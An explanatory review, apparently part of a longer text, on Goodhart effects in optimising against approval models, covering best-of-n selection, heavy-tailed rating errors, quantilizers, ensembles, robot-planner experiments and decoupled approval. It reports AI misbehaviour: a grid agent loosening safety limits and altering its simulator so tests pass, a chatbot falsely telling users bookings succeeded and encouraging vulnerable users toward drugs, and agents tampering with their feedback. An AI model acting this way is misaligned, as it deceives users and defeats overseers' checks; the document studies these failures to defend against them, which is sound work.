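The expected value peaks at about 0.56, with seven candidates. Near thirty candidates, picking the best-rated plan becomes worse than picking one at random. With a thousand, the result would be good again, because some ordinary plan would usually score above 4. But this assumes that persuasive plans never score above 4, and a larger search might well find some that do.

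Approval is still a decent guide to these plans overall. Its correlation with true value is about 0.49, compared with 0.71 when the persuasive plans are excluded. A company that checked its approval model on typical pairs of plans would find it mostly right. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whether or Where?* that such a check can miss the problem because best-of-$n$ selection depends almost entirely on the top $1/n$ of scores. A fault confined to the top 1% hardly shows until $n$ approaches 100, so good results when choosing among four candidates are weak evidence that the model will work well with a hundred.

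RLHF can produce the same rise and fall without anyone choosing from a batch. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two have a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2% and a true acceptability of 0.4, but a flawed approval model scores it highest, at 0.64, against 0.62 and 0.48 for the other two. Before training, true acceptability averages 0.743. Training raises the average to 0.82 when the penalty $\tau$ for moving away from the starting system is 0.1, and to 0.85 when $\tau$ is 0.02. When $\tau$ is 0.001, the system gives the third answer almost every time and the average falls to 0.40.

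### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the effects of Goodhart's law into four kinds, and each has a counterpart in plan approval.

The optimizer's curse is of the *regressional* kind, in which the winner is partly good and partly lucky. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest is probably not the best. This kind seems the easiest to handle, because shrinking the scores corrects the forecast.

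In the *extremal* kind, a pattern that holds among ordinary plans breaks down among unusual ones. Short migration plans may tend to be better because their writers understood the job, but a search through thousands of drafts for the shortest could find a one-line plan that copies the database without making a backup. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as the search grows stronger. The persuasive plans in the calculation are an example, since they hardly matter in a batch of four.

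*Causal* effects arise when the approver relies on something that accompanies good plans without making them good. People who think ahead tend to write a section on how to undo a migration, so the developer reasonably takes such a section as a good sign. An agent trained to include one will win approval whether or not the undo steps work. A similar mistake is to reward a means as if it were the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which including even a small reward for the means in the objective leads to very poor results.

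In the *adversarial* kind, a person or system with other aims exploits the approver's method. An agent that has learned that the developer stops reading after page two could mention the billing program on page four. Armstrong's siren worlds are an extreme version. The calculations above don't cover this case because they assume persuasive plans turn up at a fixed rate of 1 in 100, but an adversary can produce them on purpose.

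### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

A plan may get a very high score because it is very good or because the approver made a very large mistake. Which explanation is more likely depends on how quickly mistakes become rarer as they get larger. This happens extremely fast if mistakes follow a normal distribution, but if the distribution is *heavy-tailed*, mistakes of almost any size remain possible.

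Suppose a good plan is worth 1 and a bad plan is worth 0. The table shows how many times more likely a good plan is than a bad one to receive a given score, under three error distributions. The Laplace distribution lies between the other two, and the heavy-tailed example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
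| 2 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 90 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | about 290 million | 2.7 | 1.2 |

A score of 20 is very strong evidence of a good plan if rating errors are normally distributed, but hardly any evidence if they are heavy-tailed, because an error of 20 is then nearly as likely as an error of 19.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for plans whose true value has an upper limit and whose rating errors are independent of that value. As the number of candidates grows, the expected true value of the top-rated plan approaches the upper limit if the errors are normal. If they follow a Laplace distribution, it levels off above the pool's average. If they are heavy-tailed, it eventually returns to that average, so any improvement from a moderate search disappears in a very large one.

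However, normal errors are not always safe. Suppose good plans' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while bad plans' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because bad plans range from obviously hopeless to very slick. A score of 2 is twice as likely to come from a good plan, but a score of 6 is about 1,500 times as likely to come from a bad one. Both Gui and colleagues and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) find that normally distributed scores can cause overoptimisation when bad candidates vary more than good ones. Gui and colleagues show that choosing the top-scoring candidate can then be worse than choosing at random.

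Heavy tails also weaken the usual safeguard in RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting system. Thomas Kwa and two co-authors described this problem in 2024 under the name *catastrophic Goodhart*. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a rating error larger than $t$ is $1/t^3$, so an error above a million has a probability of $10^{-18}$. A new system behaves exactly like the old one 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces an answer overrated by more than a million. Errors that large average 1.5 million, so the new system's average score rises by about 1,500. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the penalty measures, is only about 0.03, because the system's behaviour has changed so little. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.26 standard deviations. The higher score comes from rating errors, and the true value of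 the system's answers has barely changed.

Best-of-n selection is less exposed, because it can't choose an answer whose probability is $10^{-18}$ unless that answer is among the $n$ candidates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of tails heavier than a normal distribution's, but that class does not include tails as heavy as the $1/t^3$ in the example.

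### A bound that holds for any error

These results require some knowledge of how the errors are distributed. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) prove a bound that requires only the spread of the errors. They developed it for robots that use an approval model to help choose movements, but it applies to any fixed set of $N$ candidate plans.

The theorem compares a way of selecting plans with picking one at random. The *apparent gain* is how much selection raises the average score, and the *true gain* is how much it raises the average true value. Bakshi and Bose show that

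$$|\text{true gain} - \text{apparent gain}| \le \sigma_e \times s.$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the approver's error across the candidates, and $s$ measures how far the selection method is from a random pick. Let $w_i$ be the probability of choosing plan $i$ divided by its probability under a random pick. Then $s$ is the square root of the average of $(w_i-1)^2$ across the candidates. Choosing at random among the $k$ best-rated of $N$ plans gives $s = \sqrt{N/k-1}$. With 100 plans, taking the single best-rated plan gives $s = 9.95$, while picking at random from the ten best-rated gives $s = 3$.

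The proof starts from the difference between the two gains, which is the average, across all candidates, of $w_i - 1$ times the amount by which the plan's error exceeds the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average cannot exceed the product of the two factors' spreads, $s$ and $\sigma_e$. The difference reaches this limit when the approver overrates each plan in exact proportion to the extra weight that selection gives it.

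An error that affects every plan's rating equally cancels out when the plans are compared with each other. If the agent's confident tone makes the developer overrate every plan by 3 points, the ranking and the winner's lead over the average stay the same. But a developer who accepts any plan scoring above a fixed threshold will accept more bad ones if every score is 3 points too high.

Suppose four migration plans score 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so taking the top plan has an apparent gain of 2, and $s$ is $\sqrt3$. If the errors have a spread of 1, the true gain is at least 2 − 1.73, or 0.27. The selection rule with the best worst case takes the top plan about 85% of the time and the second plan otherwise, which guarantees a slightly larger gain of 0.29. It sometimes takes the second plan because a single large error would do the most harm if it fell on the top plan.

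If the spread of the errors is at least as large as the spread of the scores (1.22 in this example), no selection method can guarantee a gain over picking at random. Bakshi and Bose also express this condition as a correlation. With true value on the same scale as the scores, a gain can be guaranteed only if approval and true value are positively correlated across the candidates being considered. In their robot experiments, a model's accuracy on ordinary test comparisons did not predict that correlation.

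The bound covers the worst case, so under hard selection it is often far below the true gain. In the first worked example, the best-rated of 100 plans has an apparent gain of about 3.55, and the errors have a spread of 1. The guaranteed gain is 3.55 − 9.95, or −6.4, although the true gain averages 1.77. The gap arises because the theorem allows for almost all of the error falling on the winning plan, which would hardly ever happen with independent normal errors but might with adversarial ones.

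### Very capable optimisers

Best-of-n selection can only pick from the plans the agent writes, but a sufficiently capable agent could search everything it could bring about for whatever scores highest. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this case. A designer has true preferences about outcomes but can give the agent only an imperfect version of them, such as an approval model. The agent then learns how the world works and maximises that version.

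Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designer's preferences with one that knows the world well but pursues an arbitrary goal. The first is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second may rearrange everything to suit its goal. The researchers call a result catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes. In one of their examples, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and has to minimise outages. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent does two things that a less competent one couldn't. It loosens the safety limits that trigger the shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

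Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information that the agent's objective must contain about the designer's true preferences if the result is to stay above the threshold:

$$\text{information} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(V \,\|\, \varepsilon).$$

Here $V$ is the safety threshold and $\varepsilon$ is roughly what an arbitrary goal would achieve. The divergence compares two coin tosses, one with probability $V$ of heads and the other with probability $\varepsilon$. The number $p$ is the highest chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might be in. If $p$ is small, the designer has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unreachable.

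Marklund and colleagues argue that this minimum is impractically large. Fully describing one outcome of a coding agent's work might take terabytes, and the objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But the formula measures the information needed to find a safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe it fully. If $V$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $p$ is one in a million, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes. Their conclusion therefore holds only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

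The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good tells the agent nothing about any other. Real approvers' judgements carry over from one outcome to another, since someone who dislikes losing one set of orders will dislike losing another. An extended version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information needed would remain very large. This version still doesn't let the agent learn anything from one group about another.

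Their second result, which they call *Goldilocks' Law*, is more encouraging. However little information the designer can convey, some objective and some limited amount of optimisation will do better than the harmless baseline, provided that some default ways of acting are better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable amount exists but does not give the designer a way to find it.

Both results concern an objective that is fixed in advance and judged by outcomes. They fit an approval model that engineers train once and then optimise against for a long time. They fit less well when a developer reads each new plan, because every review adds information. Marklund and colleagues suggest continuing to learn people's preferences as a possible remedy.

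### Searching less and doubting high scores

One way to search less is to use a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It chooses at random from the top fraction of candidates instead of taking the best. If persuasive bad plans make up 1% of a large pool, as in the second example, choosing from the top tenth picks one of them 10% of the time. The expected true value is then about 0.65, which is higher than best-of-n achieves with any batch size in the table, and it stays the same however large the pool becomes.

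A quantilizer that uses the top tenth of plans can make any plan at most ten times as likely as it was before selection. If the agent writes a disastrous plan once in a thousand attempts, the quantilizer will choose one at most once in a hundred. This limit protects against disaster only if disastrous plans are rare to begin with, and RLHF may already have made persuasive disastrous plans common.

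When the scores are sound, choosing from a top fraction of the plans instead of taking the best-rated one lowers quality. Without the persuasive plans, choosing from the top tenth gives an average value of 1.24, against 1.77 for the best of 100. The right fraction also depends on the errors in the scores. In the example with persuasive plans, choosing from the top 1% gives an average of about −3.3, because most plans in that group are persuasive and bad. For some heavy-tailed errors, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that selecting less than the top 14% can do harm even if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99.

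Another approach, *pessimism*, lowers a plan's score more when that score is more uncertain. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this for best-of-n selection. They train a small network to predict the approval model's internal response to typical answers. When the network predicts badly, the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from its score. They prove that, in a simplified setting, this beats ordinary best-of-n by a margin that grows with the number of candidates.

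Suppose the persuasive plans look unusual enough to lose 3 points while ordinary plans lose 1. A persuasive plan's score falls from 4 to 1, so any ordinary plan that originally scored above 2 will beat it. In a batch of 100, a persuasive plan would almost never win. But an excellent plan that is just as unusual would lose too, and people often turn to an AI system for ideas they would not have had themselves. Yu and colleagues similarly criticize methods that keep the whole selection close to typical answers as too cautious. Pessimism also fails against a bad plan that looks ordinary.

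Both remedies are harder to apply when approvers don't behave as the formulas assume, for example by reading the hundredth plan as carefully as the first. In the first worked example, the winner's true value is $m_n/\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. If reading sixteen plans instead of four raised $\sigma$ from 1 to 3, the winner's value would fall from 0.73 to 0.56, and the developer would do better to ask for only four.

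The formulas also treat the candidates as independent, but sixteen drafts from one agent may all overlook the same billing program. The developer then has less choice than the number of drafts suggests, and no selection method can avoid a flaw that every draft shares. Rating error is also unlikely to be independent of a plan's true value, because a flawed plan has more problems that a confident summary can hide. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independent error and classifies outcomes by whether the goal keeps improving as the proxy rises, though a developer would still have to find out which case applies.

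Using Bakshi and Bose's bound requires estimating the spread of the approver's error by comparing the scores with a better judgement of the same plans. They point out that a person whose preferences trained the approval model can't detect a bias they share with it. If the developer likes short plans and the model learned that preference from the developer, their ratings will seem to confirm each other. A second reviewer without that preference might notice the bias, and a trial migration that counts the lost orders might also reveal it.

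## Experiments that optimise a model of human approval

The last section's calculations assumed particular kinds of rating error. To find out what errors approval models make, researchers need to know the true value of the candidates, and paying people to judge many thousands of them is expensive. Many experiments therefore use a large approval model in place of people. Researchers call it the *gold* scorer and treat its scores as true value by definition. They train a smaller approval model on the gold scorer's choices between pairs of answers, then select more and more strongly for answers that the smaller model rates highly and measure how the gold score changes.

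### Where the gold score peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first systematic experiment of this kind. The gold scorer had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the approval models had between 3 million and 3 billion. The gold scorer compared 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, and a tenth of these comparisons served as a test set. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the approval models with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning.

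Both methods raised the gold score at first and later lowered it, while the approval model's own score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in average gold score over the starting system. The distance $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimised system from the starting one, so it measures how far optimisation has gone. For best-of-n the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which makes $d$ about 0.8 with 4 candidates, 1.9 with 100 and 2.4 with 1,000. $\alpha$ sets how much the gold score gains as $d$ grows, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors in the approval model reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues estimated both from the data, separately for each method.

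Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25 (invented values). The gain in the best-of-n formula then peaks at 1, when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, or about 150 candidates. With 22,000 candidates, $d$ is 3 and the gain drops to 0.75. In the reinforcement learning formula the loss grows more slowly with distance, but reinforcement learning also moves much further from the starting system.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results accurately.

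Larger approval models had a smaller $\beta$, so they withstood more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 even the larger models did little better than guessing. When the system that wrote the answers was larger, it gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. The penalty for moving away from the starting system, the usual safeguard in RLHF, ended the movement sooner but gave no better gold score at any given distance, so stopping the training early would have worked as well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

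In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao, Schulman and Hilton attributed the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, as when an approval model keeps rewarding longer answers long after the extra length has stopped helping. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart effects, because their systems, from the GPT-3 family, were too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose. They warned that the formulas might break down for systems capable of such manipulation.

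### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}.$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, and $K$ is the divergence that selection may reach, which is the square of $d$ above. The reasoning behind the formula is short. $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers, and they reveal nothing about any others. If the answers' true values follow a normal distribution, the best of $2M$ answers is at most about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above the average, so no method of selection can gain more than that. A separate argument shows that a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The tighter limit applies. (The full theorem also allows for comparisons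 that have no bearing on the request at hand.)

To test the part about comparisons, Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and approval models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the approval models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding new requests as the number grew. Each model then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For the smallest approval model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score reached, compared with 80% for a curve based on $\sqrt M$ and 57% for a straight line.

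These returns diminish very quickly. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, the formula implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises the gain by 3.7%. Squaring the number of comparisons, from 10,000 to 100 million, raises it by 41%. The experiment's range, from 600 to 300,000, is slightly less than one squaring. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the measured percentages may not match these exactly.

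The formula also suggests that the strength of selection, $K$, should grow in step with $\log M$, because a smaller $K$ wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation. When the number of candidates, $n$, is large, $K$ is close to $\log n - 1$, so a company that doubles its comparisons can roughly double its candidates too.

The evidence for diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. With the smallest model, a curve based on plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, and it fitted very slightly better when random errors changed about a third of the gold scorer's choices. The square root fitted better for the two larger models. Aouad and colleagues used the gold scores to find each model's best number of candidates. A company without a gold scorer would have to guess that number.

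### Robots that search for highly rated plans

The candidates in those experiments were written answers. Bakshi and Bose, whose bound on the gap between apparent and true gains appeared in the last section, tested simulated robots that choose among movement plans. The robots included two walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and an arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate.

Each robot started with a controller trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At every step, the planner took the controller's plan for the next 20 movements and varied it at random to make 256 plans. An approval model scored each one. The robot then averaged the plans, giving more weight to those with higher scores, made the first movement of the averaged plan, and planned again. A gentle search weights the plans almost equally, while a hard search puts almost all the weight on the top-rated ones. The planner ran each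 plan in the exact simulator, so it could not fail by mispredicting the robot's movements.

The approval models learned from people or from a program that imitated a fallible rater. For the walkers, Bakshi and Bose used 2,000 existing comparisons by crowd workers. For the arm, they also compared pairs of video clips themselves, without knowing which clip had the higher true score. The table gives the true score, averaged over 10 or 20 runs.

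| Task and comparisons | Controller without search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 by crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 by crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 by a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 by one author | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 by a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

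Hard search on an approval model was worse than no search in every row. Hard search on the true score was better than no search except on Hopper, so most of the damage came from the approval models. The worst case was the drawer with human comparisons, where the true score fell by 76%. The arm opened the drawer in 0 of 20 runs, while the controller on its own had opened it in 10 of 10.

Ordinary checks did not reveal the problem in advance. The approval models correctly predicted between 75% and 97% of the comparisons held back from training, and the model that scored 97% led to the worst result. The author's judgements were also accurate, matching the true ranking in 97.6% of the cases where the author expressed a preference.

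The failure came from the 55 pairs, out of 300, that the author could not tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose retrained the model with all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the 245 pairs the author had decided, also in their true order, it never did. Dropping 55 pairs at random instead also gave 6 out of 10, so the smaller number of comparisons did not cause the failure. A planner that varies one decent plan 256 times produces mostly plans that are hard to tell apart, and the author's comparisons contained little information about how to rank those. Similarly, the developer of the online shop might reject every reckless migration and still give an approval model little help in choosing among 256 versions of the overnight copy.

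With the human comparisons, the arm ended up pulling at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the program's comparisons, it stopped in a corner that the training data never covered and that the approval model rated highly. This second approval model correctly predicted 88% of held-back comparisons, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true scores of the plans it was used to choose among.

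Hard search helped on another task, opening a window, where it raised the true score from 295 to between 375 and 392, whatever the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons from 500 to 2,000 made hard search safe on the drawer task, with a score of 948, but the score on the plate task was still only 319.

Simple best-of-n selection failed in a similar way. With 500 comparisons by the program, choosing the highest-rated of 16 or more movements was worse than choosing one at random, but with 2,000 comparisons it was better for every number of candidates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that control robots from images and instructions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured those whose scores were too high. Choosing at random, but with more weight on higher-scoring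 candidates, helped only modestly, and the best weighting depended on the type of error.

Bakshi and Bose also tried several remedies under hard search. The safest ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans by their true scores, then limited the planner's search according to how often the approval model agreed with those rankings. The arm succeeded in all 50 runs of each drawer and plate setting and kept between 86% and 94% of the controller's score. The remedy prevented failures, but the arm still did slightly worse than it would have with no planner. With the human comparisons, the remedy worked by switching the search off.

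A real robot would need a person to rank those 100 pairs, so the authors also tested human rankings. When the author whose preferences had trained the approval model ranked the pairs, the planner relied too heavily on the model and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the drawer opened in all 10.

Collecting comparisons on behaviour that the planner itself had produced helped most. When Bakshi and Bose spent half of a budget of 500 comparisons this way, the drawer score under hard search rose from 504 to 834. When they also used five approval models and subtracted a penalty for disagreement among them, the score reached 975, which is better than the controller alone. These experiments were small, with simulated robots, small approval models and two people judging the clips, but they show that a person can judge almost every clear case correctly and still train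 an approval model that ruins a search.

### How common the problem is

Gui and colleagues found less trouble with language models. They tested 13 approval models on five kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, which gave 65 pairings. A program could check the answers, so they needed no gold scorer. They used each model to choose among up to 32 answers per question. In 59 pairings, the top-scoring eighth of answers were at least as good as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in programming. In the worst, choosing the best-rated of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points.

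Choosing from fewer candidates recovered about 9 points on average in those six pairings. Gui and colleagues' measure of the top-scoring answers predicted where such a limit would help, but an approval model's ordinary accuracy in ranking answers predicted it nearly as well. That seems to contradict the robot results. The results probably differ because Gui and colleagues measured accuracy on the same kind of answers that the models later had to choose among, while the robots' held-back comparisons came from behaviour unlike the planner's candidates. A company should therefore learn more from testing its approval model on the agent's current plans than from testing it on old data.

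### Several approval models instead of one

If approval models make different mistakes, a bad plan that scores too high on one may not do so on the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five approval models on the same comparisons with different random starting points. They reversed a quarter of the gold scorer's choices to imitate human inconsistency. They then scored each answer either by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method showed any overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, even with 12,500 candidates, whereas plain averaging did. In reinforcement learning, preventing overoptimisation also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting system.

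This was a favourable test, because the reversed choices were random. If raters share a preference, all five models will learn it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what follows. If $J$ models have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

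Averaging the scores of five models with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 60% of a single model's variance. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot bring it below 50%. Penalising disagreement doesn't help with shared errors either, because models that make the same mistake agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone cannot reveal such a mistake, so finding it requires outside evidence of quality. In the robot experiments, disagreement among five approval models understated their true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

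Afrin and Shihab also tested five existing models on school mathematics problems, with 32 candidate answers to each. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than a single model did on average, and overestimated the quality of the chosen answers less. None of the cleverer ways to combine the scores, including taking the lowest, clearly beat the average. Averaging picked a correct answer to only 10% of the 120 test problems, though about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates. The system that wrote the answers was very weak and the test covered a single task, so the small benefit may not carry over to better systems.

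### Distrusting unusual answers

The pessimistic method of Yu and colleagues, introduced in the last section, lowers the scores of answers that look unusual. They tested it with a small language model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the number of candidates that worked best and then with 512.

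| Test | Approval model alone | Approval model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 82.6, then 81.1 | 81.3, then 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 13.6, then 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 18.5, then 11.0 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

On GSM8K, adding the pessimism penalty to the approval model prevented most of the decline and beat the best result the approval model achieved alone. On the two harder tests, using the penalty alone to choose the most typical answer, without judging quality, worked better than consulting the approval model at all. The penalty had learned what was typical only from school mathematics, so its success on the other tests is encouraging. But the result also means that using the approval model led to worse choices on the hardest questions, where a user would most want help in choosing.

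Yu and colleagues give an example of an answer the penalty catches, a long, methodical but wrong solution to a problem about laundry that scored higher than 99.8% of the candidates. The answer was unusual because it also ignored the instruction about how to present the final number, so some of the improvement may come from filtering out badly formatted answers.

### Approvers who can be manipulated

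A gold scorer applies the same standard to every comparison. Real people tire, which would probably make them easier to exploit than these experiments suggest. They can also learn from earlier mistakes and notice when answers begin to exploit their weaknesses, which would probably make them harder to exploit. Experiments with a fixed scorer can't show which effect is larger. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiments also leave out cases where people choose what only appears to match their wishes. In an earlier experiment, a robot hand trained on human comparisons learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Such mistakes can't occur with a gold scorer, because its choices are correct by definition.

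Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, deliberately built such mistakes into the approver. They started with a small chatbot that its makers had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. In each round, the simulated users rated their conversations, and the researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

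In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a flight or something similar, but the booking tool always returned an error. The users could not see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was telling users that the booking had succeeded, carrying on as if it had never tried, or suggesting that they might not want to travel after all. In other settings, it encouraged users who wanted to return to drugs or violence, left out the drawbacks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also developed these behaviours.

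In the version about drugs and violence, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users give good ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot still learned to recognise these users from their descriptions of themselves and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that these users were gullible. No one had to intend the targeting, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest ratings.

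The harmful behaviour was also hard to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change after training, and they showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

They tried two kinds of safeguard. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of it, but improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in several settings. But in the drugs and politics settings, the chatbot still learned some harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through.

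These results do not show how often real users would reward such behaviour, because Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward it, and they concede that one of their settings is unrealistic. The simulated users also never found out what had happened to them, whereas a real traveller would discover by the time they reached the airport that their booking did not exist, and might then rate the chatbot very differently. Ratings given after the fact would still miss some harmful behaviour. When the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which would leave them with no missing booking to discover.

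## Experiments that train agents on approval of each step

The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiment rated whole conversations, so the training rewarded anything the chatbot did early that led to a better final rating. Christiano's approval-directed agent would instead be judged on each action separately, by how sensible the action looks beforehand. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested two training methods that build on his idea.

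### How a later score can reward an earlier trick

Suppose the agent that migrates the online shop's orders works in two steps. It first writes the checks used to judge whether the migration succeeded, and the developer rates them. Then it writes the migration, and a program scores the migration by the share of checks it passes. The agent could write thorough checks that compare every order in the two databases, or easy ones that only confirm the new database opens. The numbers in the table are invented.

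| Checks | Developer's rating of the checks | Migration's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning values an action by its own reward plus all later rewards. It therefore trains the agent to write easy checks, even though the developer rated them lower. If only the final score counted, the easy checks would have a larger advantage, 1.0 to 0.7.

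Training on approval of each step rewards the agent's checks only according to the developer's rating, which favours thorough checks over easy ones by 0.8 to 0.6. The migration's score still trains the agent to write better migrations, but it no longer affects how the agent writes checks. The developer only has to find easy checks a little less useful, even without realising that they would make a bad migration look good.

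Rating each step isn't enough to stop the agent from being rewarded for the trick, because the developer gives the same ratings under both methods. The agent loses that reward only when later scores no longer count towards earlier steps.

### Decoupled approval

An agent trained this way could still gain by interfering with the rating, for instance by altering the file that stores the developer's scores. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove that advantage. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probabilities. It carries out one and asks for approval of the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

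Suppose the agent can either work, which the approver rates 1, or tamper, which the approver rates 0 but which adds 10 to whatever rating the file records next. If the agent gets ratings for what it does, work earns 1 and tampering earns 10. Now suppose that approval is decoupled and the agent tampers half the time. Its questions about work receive an average recorded rating of 6, and its questions about tampering receive 5. Tampering has raised both averages by 5, so work is still ahead by 1. In general,

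$$\text{average recorded rating of } k = \delta(k) + \bar{c},$$

where $\delta(k)$ is the approver's real rating of action $k$ and $\bar{c}$ is the average amount that tampering adds. Because the agent's choice of what to do is independent of its choice of what to ask about, $\bar{c}$ is the same for every $k$ and can't change which action comes out ahead.

An approval gate gives similar protection, since the developer rates a plan before the agent can carry it out. With decoupling, the developer can't veto a plan, but the agent doesn't have to wait for the rating before it acts.

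Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world, described in *REALab* (2020), where an agent can physically disturb its own feedback. The distance between two blocks represents the rating, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. Its main task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The researchers tested approval with two standard learning algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning, and the table gives their results in that order.

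| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
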